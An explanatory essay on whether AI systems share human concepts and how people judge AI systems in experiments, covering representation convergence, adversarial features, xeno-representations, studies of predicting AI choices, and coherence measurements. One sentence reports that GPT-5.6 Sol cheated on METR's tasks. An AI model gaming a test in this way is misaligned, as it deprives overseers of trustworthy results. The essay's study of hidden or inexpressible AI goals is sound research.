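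## Whether different minds come to draw the same distinctions

If every capable mind came to draw roughly the distinctions that people draw, people would seldom be as limited as the observer who sees only odd and even. An AI system could still have a goal that nobody shared or had noticed, but someone could put it into words. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for this kind of convergence, and researchers have looked for it inside neural networks. Researchers have also found networks that classify pictures by patterns people cannot see.

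### Why simple ideas may be hard to avoid

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that people could talk with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways.

The first is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations. A mind that took in whole scenes at once would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divides the scene into objects, it can notice that one of them has stayed the same. Minsky thinks minds similarly need the idea of a goal to manage their time. He sees no way to prove that all intelligent problem-solvers break hard problems into easier ones, but he knows of no other method as powerful.

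His second reason is what he calls the sparseness principle, that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the rules of Turing machines, starting with the smallest sets. Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky regards this as a simple form of counting. Any other way to count would need a much more complicated machine, so he expects an evolving mind to find the ordinary way first.

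Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose someone tries to leave out the number 4 and makes 2 plus 2 equal 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent again, the numbers have new names but the same properties. If someone instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, 6 becomes 0 and 4 plus 5 becomes 3, so the system is no use for counting things. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic or vastly more complicated.

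Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". The experiment covered a few thousand machines written in one notation, and what counts as simple can depend on the notation, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Arithmetic may also allow unusually little variation. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail somewhere, because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also accepts that people may be unable to understand what very advanced aliens care about.

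His argument therefore works best for ideas that help with almost any goal, such as number, object and cause. An interpreter could start from these, much as Yudkowsky's traveller started from the meshing gears. But a final goal need not be simple, so the interpreter might fail to work it out.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects minds to share concepts because of how the physical world is organised. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs to know only its angle. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most of the world allows short summaries like this, that many kinds of mind will learn to use them, and that these summaries are the concepts people already have. The last claim does not follow from the other two, because many machines might settle on the same useful summary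 before any person had thought of it.

In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says he does not expect every mind to use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. He claims that no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to snow, so if two people both have the concept, a few examples are enough to show that they mean the same thing. If other natural abstractions did lie arbitrarily close, learning a word would take an impossibly large number of examples.

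Other participants object that concepts depend on tools and tasks. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both groups knew the same sea, but this shared environment did not give them the same concepts. Still, the anthropologists' mistake was discovered, and a stranger to both traditions can now follow an explanation of the method. Concepts can therefore differ greatly and still be translatable.

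Another objection is more worrying for judgements about goals. People's concept of a tree probably depends mostly on what trees are like, but their concept of justice may depend on social instincts that evolution happened to give them. A machine without those instincts could share people's concept of a tree but not their concept of justice. Its goals could likewise depend on peculiarities of its training, even if it described the physical world much as people do.

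*Natural Latents* (2025) states mathematical conditions under which two agents could in principle translate each other's concepts. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. A natural latent has to account for the connections between different parts of the world, and an agent must be able to work it out from more than one of those parts. One example is a coin's bias, which anyone can estimate closely from either of two long series of tosses. Once they know the bias, the first series does not help them predict the second.

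Two agents who both track the bias can find words for it, though they still have to work out which of their words match. The paper shows that its conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee, so there is no guarantee where the world has no natural latent. *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several of Wentworth's earlier results and also criticises the progress and methods of his research programme. It is easier to prove that minds could share a concept than to show that trained networks do.

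### How alike neural networks are

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each one. They cannot simply compare the numbers, because the two networks may use lists of different lengths.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, mostly used a measure based on nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they find the pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the captions that the language model places closest to its caption. If each list has ten entries and three picture-caption pairs appear in both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over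 all the pairs.

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of vision models, even when it had learned from text alone. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than the weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks narrows the choice. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the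 shadows of real things.

Some of their evidence suggests that models converge on human distinctions as well as on one another's. They estimated how similar colours are from how often the colours appear together in pictures, and separately from language models trained on text. Both methods roughly reproduced the arrangement people perceive, in which orange lies between red and yellow.

The highest agreement score between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from missing information. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether the rest is noise or a real difference between the models.

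### Testing the similarity against chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models, for two reasons. Some measures of similarity rise when representations contain more numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a good match by chance is more likely.

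Their correction works as follows:

1. Measure how similar two models are on matching pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the lighthouse might now go with a caption about a violinist, and measure again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times and find a threshold that chance scores seldom exceed, usually no more than 5 per cent of the time.
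4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1.

For example, if the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20. When researchers report the best match between layers, they also have to find the best match after each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. They compared global measures, which use the whole pattern of similarities, with local ones, which use only nearest neighbours. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability.

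| Measure | Type | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA, a neighbourhood version of CKA | Local | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.85 means that more capable language models fairly consistently agree more with vision models, not that the models agree about 85 per cent of neighbours. The local trend remained after the correction, and Gröger and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of measure when they compared language models with models trained on video.

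Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis in place of the Platonic one, that different networks come to represent the same things as neighbours. They found no similar convergence in how far apart the neighbours are. Two maps of a country would differ in this way if they placed the same villages next to each other but showed different distances and a different coastline. Gröger and colleagues say their hypothesis refines the Platonic one instead of refuting it, since models whose representations matched completely would also have the same neighbours.

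Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the local and global results differ because they rest on different criteria of agreement, and that these criteria fit into a single ordered scheme. If so, the question of whether two models "represent the world in the same way" has no answer until someone chooses a criterion, which makes this another measurement that depends on a frame.

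Models might also represent their inputs in similar ways and then do different things with them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the networks' shared design, and training made them less alike. The paper compares this to mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but differ greatly in how they plan and act.

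Agreement between systems about edges, or even about which pictures contain lighthouses, would be of little help to someone judging unfamiliar goals if the systems diverged when deciding what to do.

Similarity scores also don't show what a representation is about, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Two networks might both respond to stop signs, or both to property S, the pattern that Cappelen and Dever imagined appearing alongside stop signs in training photographs. If stop signs and S always appear together in the test pictures, the scores will be the same in both cases. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models, and that there is no agreement on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

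Any likeness between models and people may also come from how the models are built and trained. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, which may lead to human-like representations. Most of the text and pictures in training data also come from people. To test whether quite different minds would converge, researchers would need systems that had learned from data that didn't come from people.

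### Patterns in pictures that people do not see

By 2019, researchers had evidence that image classifiers use distinctions people miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain why a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. They call a feature useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to the image.

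A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a classifier might label cats +1 and dogs −1, using a feature that averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. Multiplying the feature by the label gives 0.2 on average, so the feature is useful. But if an invisible change to a picture can shift the feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature indicates the wrong animal, so it isn't robust.

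Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information:

1. They trained a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. They altered each photograph slightly until the classifier gave a different, chosen answer. A photograph of a dog might now produce the answer "cat", though people would still see a dog.
3. They relabelled the photographs with the classifier's new answers, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.
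4. They trained a new classifier on this collection.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier did well, although a person who learned from the same collection would have concluded that dogs are called cats. The classifier must have learned about real cats from the tiny alterations, because nothing else in the photographs matched the labels. Anyone who judged the collection by eye would have called it useless for teaching.

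Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some alterations fool a classifier without using informative features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. If two mistakes look equally silly to a person, one may still come from sensitivity to an informative feature and the other from a fault in the network.

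*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are closely connected to features people recognise, and may be easier to interpret than they look. Zhou and Firestone found that participants often chose the same labels as the machine for pictures that looked like noise, which also suggests that people can perceive some of what classifiers detect. Other non-robust features may be artefacts of how the photographs were collected. A classifier that relied on those would sort that collection well but might sort others badly.

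In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them. People might reject a feature that failed as soon as someone changed the camera but adopt one that predicted a disease, so a feature may be worth using even if people cannot see it.

A picture altered to fool one neural network often fools another that was trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because both networks learned similar non-robust features. If they are right, networks have converged on some distinctions that people do not see, so agreement between networks does not guarantee that people can understand the distinctions they share.

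### The search for concepts people lack

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. An unusual combination of familiar ideas would not qualify, since people who have never seen a mermaid still understand what one is. A model's skill or strange goals would not qualify either if people could describe them.

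Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers identify a representation when they can find it repeatedly, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it. They interpret it when they can say what it represents. A hypothetical feature might respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say that all four overturn an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact relation that "overturned expectation" only roughly describes.

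The opposite view is that such cases are rare or unimportant. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this view the principle of explanatory optimism and conjectures that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible for people to understand. Anyone who hopes to explain such a network completely seems to need some version of this principle.

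Pierucci and colleagues begin their case with a mathematical argument about the number of possible distinctions:

1. At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of numbers. Treat the set of possible states as infinite.
2. A property of the network can be any set of these states, such as all those in which the first number is greater than 3.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols. All possible descriptions can go into a single numbered list, with the shortest first.
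4. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the sets of states are too numerous to go into such a list.
5. Some properties therefore have no description.

A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many possible states, which changes the argument. A network of ten on-off units has 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Someone could in principle describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, but for a large network the list would be far too long to use.

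This argument alone proves nothing about trained models, because nearly all the properties counted are arbitrary collections of states that are of no use to any model. The same argument would show that most sets of whole numbers have no description, although every set a mathematician has worked with has one. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limitation and say that whether a model represents anything outside human concepts is a question for experiments.

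Another reason counting cannot settle the matter is that Cantor's theorem separates what has a description from what has none, while people need to know which descriptions they can understand. A trained network is a finite program with a finite set of weights, and together these exactly specify any distinction the network uses in its calculations. Every such distinction therefore has a description, but nobody could understand one consisting of billions of weights.

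Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, that the methods researchers use to look for concepts in a network would mostly find human ones whether or not the network contained others. To train a probe for truth, a researcher first labels sentences as true or false, then fits the probe to detect that difference in the network's activity. Another method compares parts of a network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, materials and colours. Some methods find patterns without labels, but researchers often judge even these by whether they can name the patterns.

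This is a good reason not to treat the many familiar concepts found so far as evidence that there are no unfamiliar ones, but it is not evidence that unfamiliar ones exist. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and companies then train them further on human instructions and preferences, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts. The disagreement is about how much lies outside that overlap.

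### A test for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from the model and leave the question of meaning until later. They look for an internal structure that appears reliably in different contexts. Changing it should have specific effects on what the model computes or does, and attempts to interpret it should give weak or inconsistent results while its measured behaviour stays the same.

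The second condition needs controls, since a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network will change its output. Researchers would compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. They would also choose the structure and predict its effect using one set of data, then test the prediction on another. Otherwise, someone who tried thousands of structures would find a few with striking effects by chance.

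The effects need not make sense to anyone. In one imaginary case, activating a structure makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers could easily measure this and describe it completely, so it would be an odd pattern, not a concept beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues offer stranger examples, including a region of the network's activity towards which unrelated inputs drift for no identifiable reason. All these examples are hypothetical, and their paper reports no experiments.

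The third condition is the hardest to use. If ten people give ten different labels to the same structure, it may be something nobody could understand, or they may need more time. Bat navigation would have passed the test in the 1790s, when Spallanzani could change it by experiment but had no concept of echolocation. People may also have a concept without a word for it. Pierucci and colleagues describe networks that arrange odours by similarity, and people can smell many of the differences even if their language has few words for them.

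A positive result would identify concepts that people may lack, but it would not prove that people could never acquire them. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by trying to teach people the distinction, as others have taught grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program. If people still could not sort new examples after seeing thousands of labelled ones, and no instrument or theory helped, the claim that they lacked the concept would be much stronger.

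A negative result would also need careful interpretation. Suppose researchers searched a model without using human labels and found that independent judges could name almost every structure with an important effect. If the names also let the judges predict what would happen when researchers altered the structures, the result would support explanatory optimism for that model. It would be weaker evidence about a system that had learned from radio signals or from other machines.

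### What the results would mean for goals

A system can hardly steer towards an outcome that it cannot distinguish from others. So if people could understand every important distinction a model drew, the model would be unlikely to have a goal that they could not express. A goal that combined many familiar concepts could still be hard to follow, though more work or a better notation might help.

A model with a xeno-representation has an inexpressible goal only if the unfamiliar distinction is part of what the model is trying to achieve. Finding the representation is not enough to show this, since a classifier may use a pattern nobody can see just to label cats.

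Researchers could look for evidence of this before they could interpret the distinction. They could measure the representation while the system worked and check whether the system kept acting to produce the same reading from different starting points. If the system found another route when they blocked one, the reading would look like part of a goal. This would adapt Armstrong's rough test to cases where nobody recognises what the system is pursuing.

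Researchers could then count only what the system itself registered as successes. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can register 20 degrees in a freezing room. Researchers can discover the fault with another thermometer because they know the sensor is supposed to measure temperature. If nobody understood a distinction, they would not know what the second instrument should measure. A second model that had learned the same distinction might provide a check, but if both models had learned the same mistake, their agreement would hide it.

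## How people judge AI systems in experiments

Most people judge an AI system by a few of its answers, without looking inside it, and then decide what to trust it with. Several research groups have compared such judgements with what the systems went on to do. The tasks included school mathematics, trivia and dividing up money, so participants understood what counted as success. These experiments test people's judgement under fairly easy conditions and cannot show how people would judge a system whose goal could not be expressed.

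### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Anyone who hands a decision to an AI system has to guess what it will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people in the United States made nine decisions about tokens worth real money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a busy user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the chatbot's average choice. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the researchers did not tell participants which model it was. The table shows five of the decisions.

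| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

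In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people expect an AI system to choose as people generally do. They distinguish it from self-projection, in which someone expects the system to choose as they would themselves. Their model of a prediction includes both:

prediction = H + r × (A − H) + ρ × (own choice − H)

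H is the average human choice and A is the AI system's choice. Someone who understood the system perfectly would have an r of 1 and a ρ of 0. For the gift out of 100 tokens, He and colleagues estimated r at 0.20 and ρ at 0.35. A participant who gave the average amount would therefore expect the chatbot to give about 32 tokens, one who gave 50 would expect about 40, and one who gave nothing would expect about 22. Across the nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49.

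He and colleagues also asked participants to predict how much the chatbot would give out of 200 tokens, a decision the participants had not faced themselves. The more generous participants again expected a more generous chatbot, which suggests they were not just repeating their own earlier answers.

People make the same mistake about each other. When another 300 participants predicted other people's choices, they projected their own slightly more strongly than the first group had onto the chatbot. Their predictions were still much more accurate on average, presumably because people choose much as others expect them to.

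Most of these decisions have no right answer. A chatbot that gave away half of a user's money might please a generous user but would be a bad choice for one who wanted to keep it. The guessing game does have a right answer, because the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Participants guessed 51 on average, which put the target at about 34, so GPT-4o's guess of 24 was closer than their average. They had expected it to play about as badly as they did, so projection led them to underrate it.

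The main comparison by He and colleagues used only GPT-4o and did not let it write out any reasoning. They accept that later models may choose more as people expect, but they think self-projection, in which people expect a chatbot to choose as they would, will last longer. When people would choose differently from one another, they cannot all be right that the same chatbot would choose as they do.

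### Using human difficulty to predict AI success

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect an AI system to struggle with the problems that people find hard. Judging a student by human difficulty is sensible, because solving a hard problem is better evidence of ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is better evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. Suppose a strong student solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 per cent and 15 per cent. The strong student is four times as likely to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is four times as likely to fail an easy problem but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

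In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82 per cent, while the average adult in an online sample solved 67 per cent. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign of its ability than failing a hard one.

The researchers then asked 911 participants to estimate ChatGPT's chances on ten problems each, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 per cent, which was nearly right. But participants gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. With each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person.

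The participants judging ChatGPT may have treated it as a person who was very good at mathematics, rather than relying only half as much on human difficulty. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people lowered their estimates by 3.5 points, almost as gradually as the participants judging ChatGPT did.

Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem, then revised an earlier estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that participants' confidence rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one. Their confidence fell only about 5 points more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one.

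In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Other parents had rated all of these answers as useless, but one group of participants saw mistakes that a person might plausibly make and the other saw stranger ones. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while a recommendation for baby food is a bizarre one.

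The strange mistakes reduced participants' trust in Dewey 75 per cent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey instead of some articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Few people in either group then used it, about 6 (1.3 per cent) of those who had seen strange mistakes and about 15 (3.3 per cent) of the others.

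This is close to a direct test of fair judgement, because the answers were equally useless and differed mainly in how human the mistakes looked. Participants' verdicts did depend on that difference. Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an error, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange mistake is weaker evidence against a chatbot than against a person. But participants had little way of knowing that, and someone who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food has some reason to doubt that the chatbot understands questions.

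### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a system's answer to one question to predict which others it could answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

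When the researchers paired questions at random, most answers did not change anyone's estimate, so they trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, so people evidently generalise in regular ways. BERT also predicted that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one.

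These habits can mislead people. In one example, the model Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a more capable model can give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may well trust it with elementary ones, which it can't solve.

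To look for this in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models. If b is a person's confidence that a model will answer correctly, the score is b for a right answer and α × (1 − b) for a wrong one, so α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α at 1, 80 per cent confidence scores 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. With α at 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure, wrong answers dominate the score.

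Vafa and colleagues scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when α was 1 (0.569) and lowest when α was 99 (0.379), while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392 when α was 99. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence. A difference of about 0.01 is weak evidence for this, especially since the researchers used BERT's estimates of what people would believe and sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The study gives better evidence that people often generalise wrongly than that they generalise worse about better models.

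Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, looked at how people generalise between whole subjects. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, each set on art history, video games, cities or mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Kelly and colleagues chose people and language models with similar scores in each subject, so any difference in the estimates would come from the participants' expectations.

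Participants noticed that partners had strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI system's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's. The true correlations were similar. This can be reconciled with Vafa and colleagues' finding that one answer seldom changes what people expect elsewhere, because a score out of 12 is much stronger evidence than a single answer. People may assume an AI system is generally clever until they see many failures, and then lower their expectations of everything it does.

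### What feedback corrects

Kelly and colleagues gave two-thirds of their participants the true scores after every set. The rest received no feedback, and on average they expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. They were too impressed by the AI, whereas anthropofabulation would predict that they'd hold it to an inflated human standard.

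Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets, but small errors remained after all 16. Participants still rated a high-scoring AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. The gap was about 0.2 points for a low-scoring one.

Participants were slower to learn which subjects an AI partner was good at. When a low-scoring AI system did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, even though they had been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. Their estimates for the different subjects later moved apart, but not far enough. However, each participant saw only four scores per subject, and the estimates were still changing at the end, so more feedback might have corrected them.

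Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice. Their 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The problems came in two colours. People solved 78 per cent of the blue problems and 23 per cent of the green ones, while the AI system solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI system.

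At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour. Half of them had dealt with an AI system that had a name, typed out its answers and was described as a person might be. Of these, 34 per cent gave it all the problems and 55 per cent chose the best policy. Among the other half, for whom the same system was presented as a "black box", only 15 per cent gave it all the problems, while 73 per cent chose the best policy.

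According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people make this mistake because they imagine that a single ability determines how well the AI system does on both green and blue problems. Someone who sees the AI system do far better than people on green problems concludes that it is more able, and so expects it to do better on blue ones too. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated.

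The mistake was also hard to notice. Over the final 20 problems, the best policy would average about 14.4 successes, and giving every problem to the AI system would average 13.2. Participants saw results only for the solver they chose, so anyone who stopped giving blue problems to people also stopped learning how well people did on them. AIXI had a similar difficulty in Leike and Hutter's proof, where it never learned what would have happened if it had disobeyed.

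More than half of the participants found the best policy even with the human-like system, so people can learn that a machine's strengths differ from their own. The researchers had sorted the problems by colour, which probably helped. Outside a laboratory, people would first have to work out which kinds of problem to distinguish, and they would probably start with the ones that feel different to a person.

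Ordinary experience with AI may not teach people to predict its choices. In He and colleagues' study, people who used AI more often were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, and they projected their own choices onto it about as much as other participants did. Participants received no feedback during the experiment, and everyday use seldom provides much either. People who ask a chatbot for financial advice, for example, do not usually predict its answer first and then check whether they were right.

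The experiments suggest that feedback teaches people how well a system performs overall faster than it teaches them which tasks it does well. Misjudging which tasks it does well may matter more when judging competence, because someone who correctly estimates a system's average performance can still trust it with the wrong tasks.

### Whether disapproval lowers perceived competence

A fair judge also has to ignore whether they approve of the system's goal. Stellar and Willer found that people rate wrongdoers as less competent, but they studied only judgements of people, so their results do not show whether the effect would occur with AI systems or how large it would be.

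Either result is plausible. Stellar and Willer think their participants took immoral conduct as a sign of low social intelligence, and people might not draw that conclusion about a program that sorts invoices. But people who treat a chatbot as a very able person, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants seemed to, might judge its misconduct as they would a person's.

An experiment could show two groups the same record of an AI system's results on mathematics problems. One group would learn that the system's owners use it to help schoolchildren, and the other that they use it to plan fraud. Participants would then bet on how many new problems the system would solve. A bet would be more informative than a rating because people may give a low rating just to express disapproval, but they would lose money if they let disapproval affect a bet.

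The misconduct should be unrelated to the test. If participants learned that the system had cheated on it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tasks, they would have good reason to trust its results less, whatever they thought of cheating.

### Intelligence and coherence

Judges sometimes conclude that a system has no consistent goal. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he asked experts to rank people, animals, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. The experts judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the survey as one he sent to his friends, so it may reflect the views of a fairly small circle.

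It may also reflect how easily the experts could think of a goal. In the discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader pointed out that simple behaviour is easier to describe as pursuing a goal. For instance, a ball rolling downhill can be described as minimising its potential energy. A clever system with a complicated goal would be harder to describe and so might seem less coherent, even if it pursued that goal consistently.

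Failure to see an entity's goals cannot fully explain why judges find it incoherent. In a discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reader suggested that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Google's goals are fairly clear, so the difference is probably real and due to a change in how well the company's parts work together. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling half the judges what each entity was trying to do. If those judges gave higher coherence ratings than the others, some of the apparent incoherence came from not seeing the goal.

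Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured incoherence instead of asking people about it. They gave a model the same task repeatedly and divided its errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

As an invented example, suppose the right answer to a problem is 10 and three systems get it wrong in different ways.

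| System's answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The system that answers 10 half the time makes the smallest error overall, but it counts as less coherent than the one that always answers 14. The coherence measure describes the kind of error a system makes, not how competent it is.

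Hägele and colleagues tested several leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more coherent and sometimes less. The measurements only partly support what the experts in the survey believed.

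*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper measures incoherence using a technical definition that differs from the ordinary one, and switches between the two. The table supports this objection, since a broken program that always printed 14 would count as perfectly coherent under the technical definition.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. The main comparison sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and hard questions might well cause both long reasoning and scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing runs on the same question, and they found that incoherence rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than usual for that question. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so the extra reasoning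 need not be the cause.

A system scored as incoherent could also have a goal that the researchers had not thought of, since the same behaviour can fit different goals. The system that answers 6 or 14, for example, would succeed every time if its goal were to stay at least 3 away from 10. Similarly, someone who always wants tea in the morning may drink it from a different mug each day.

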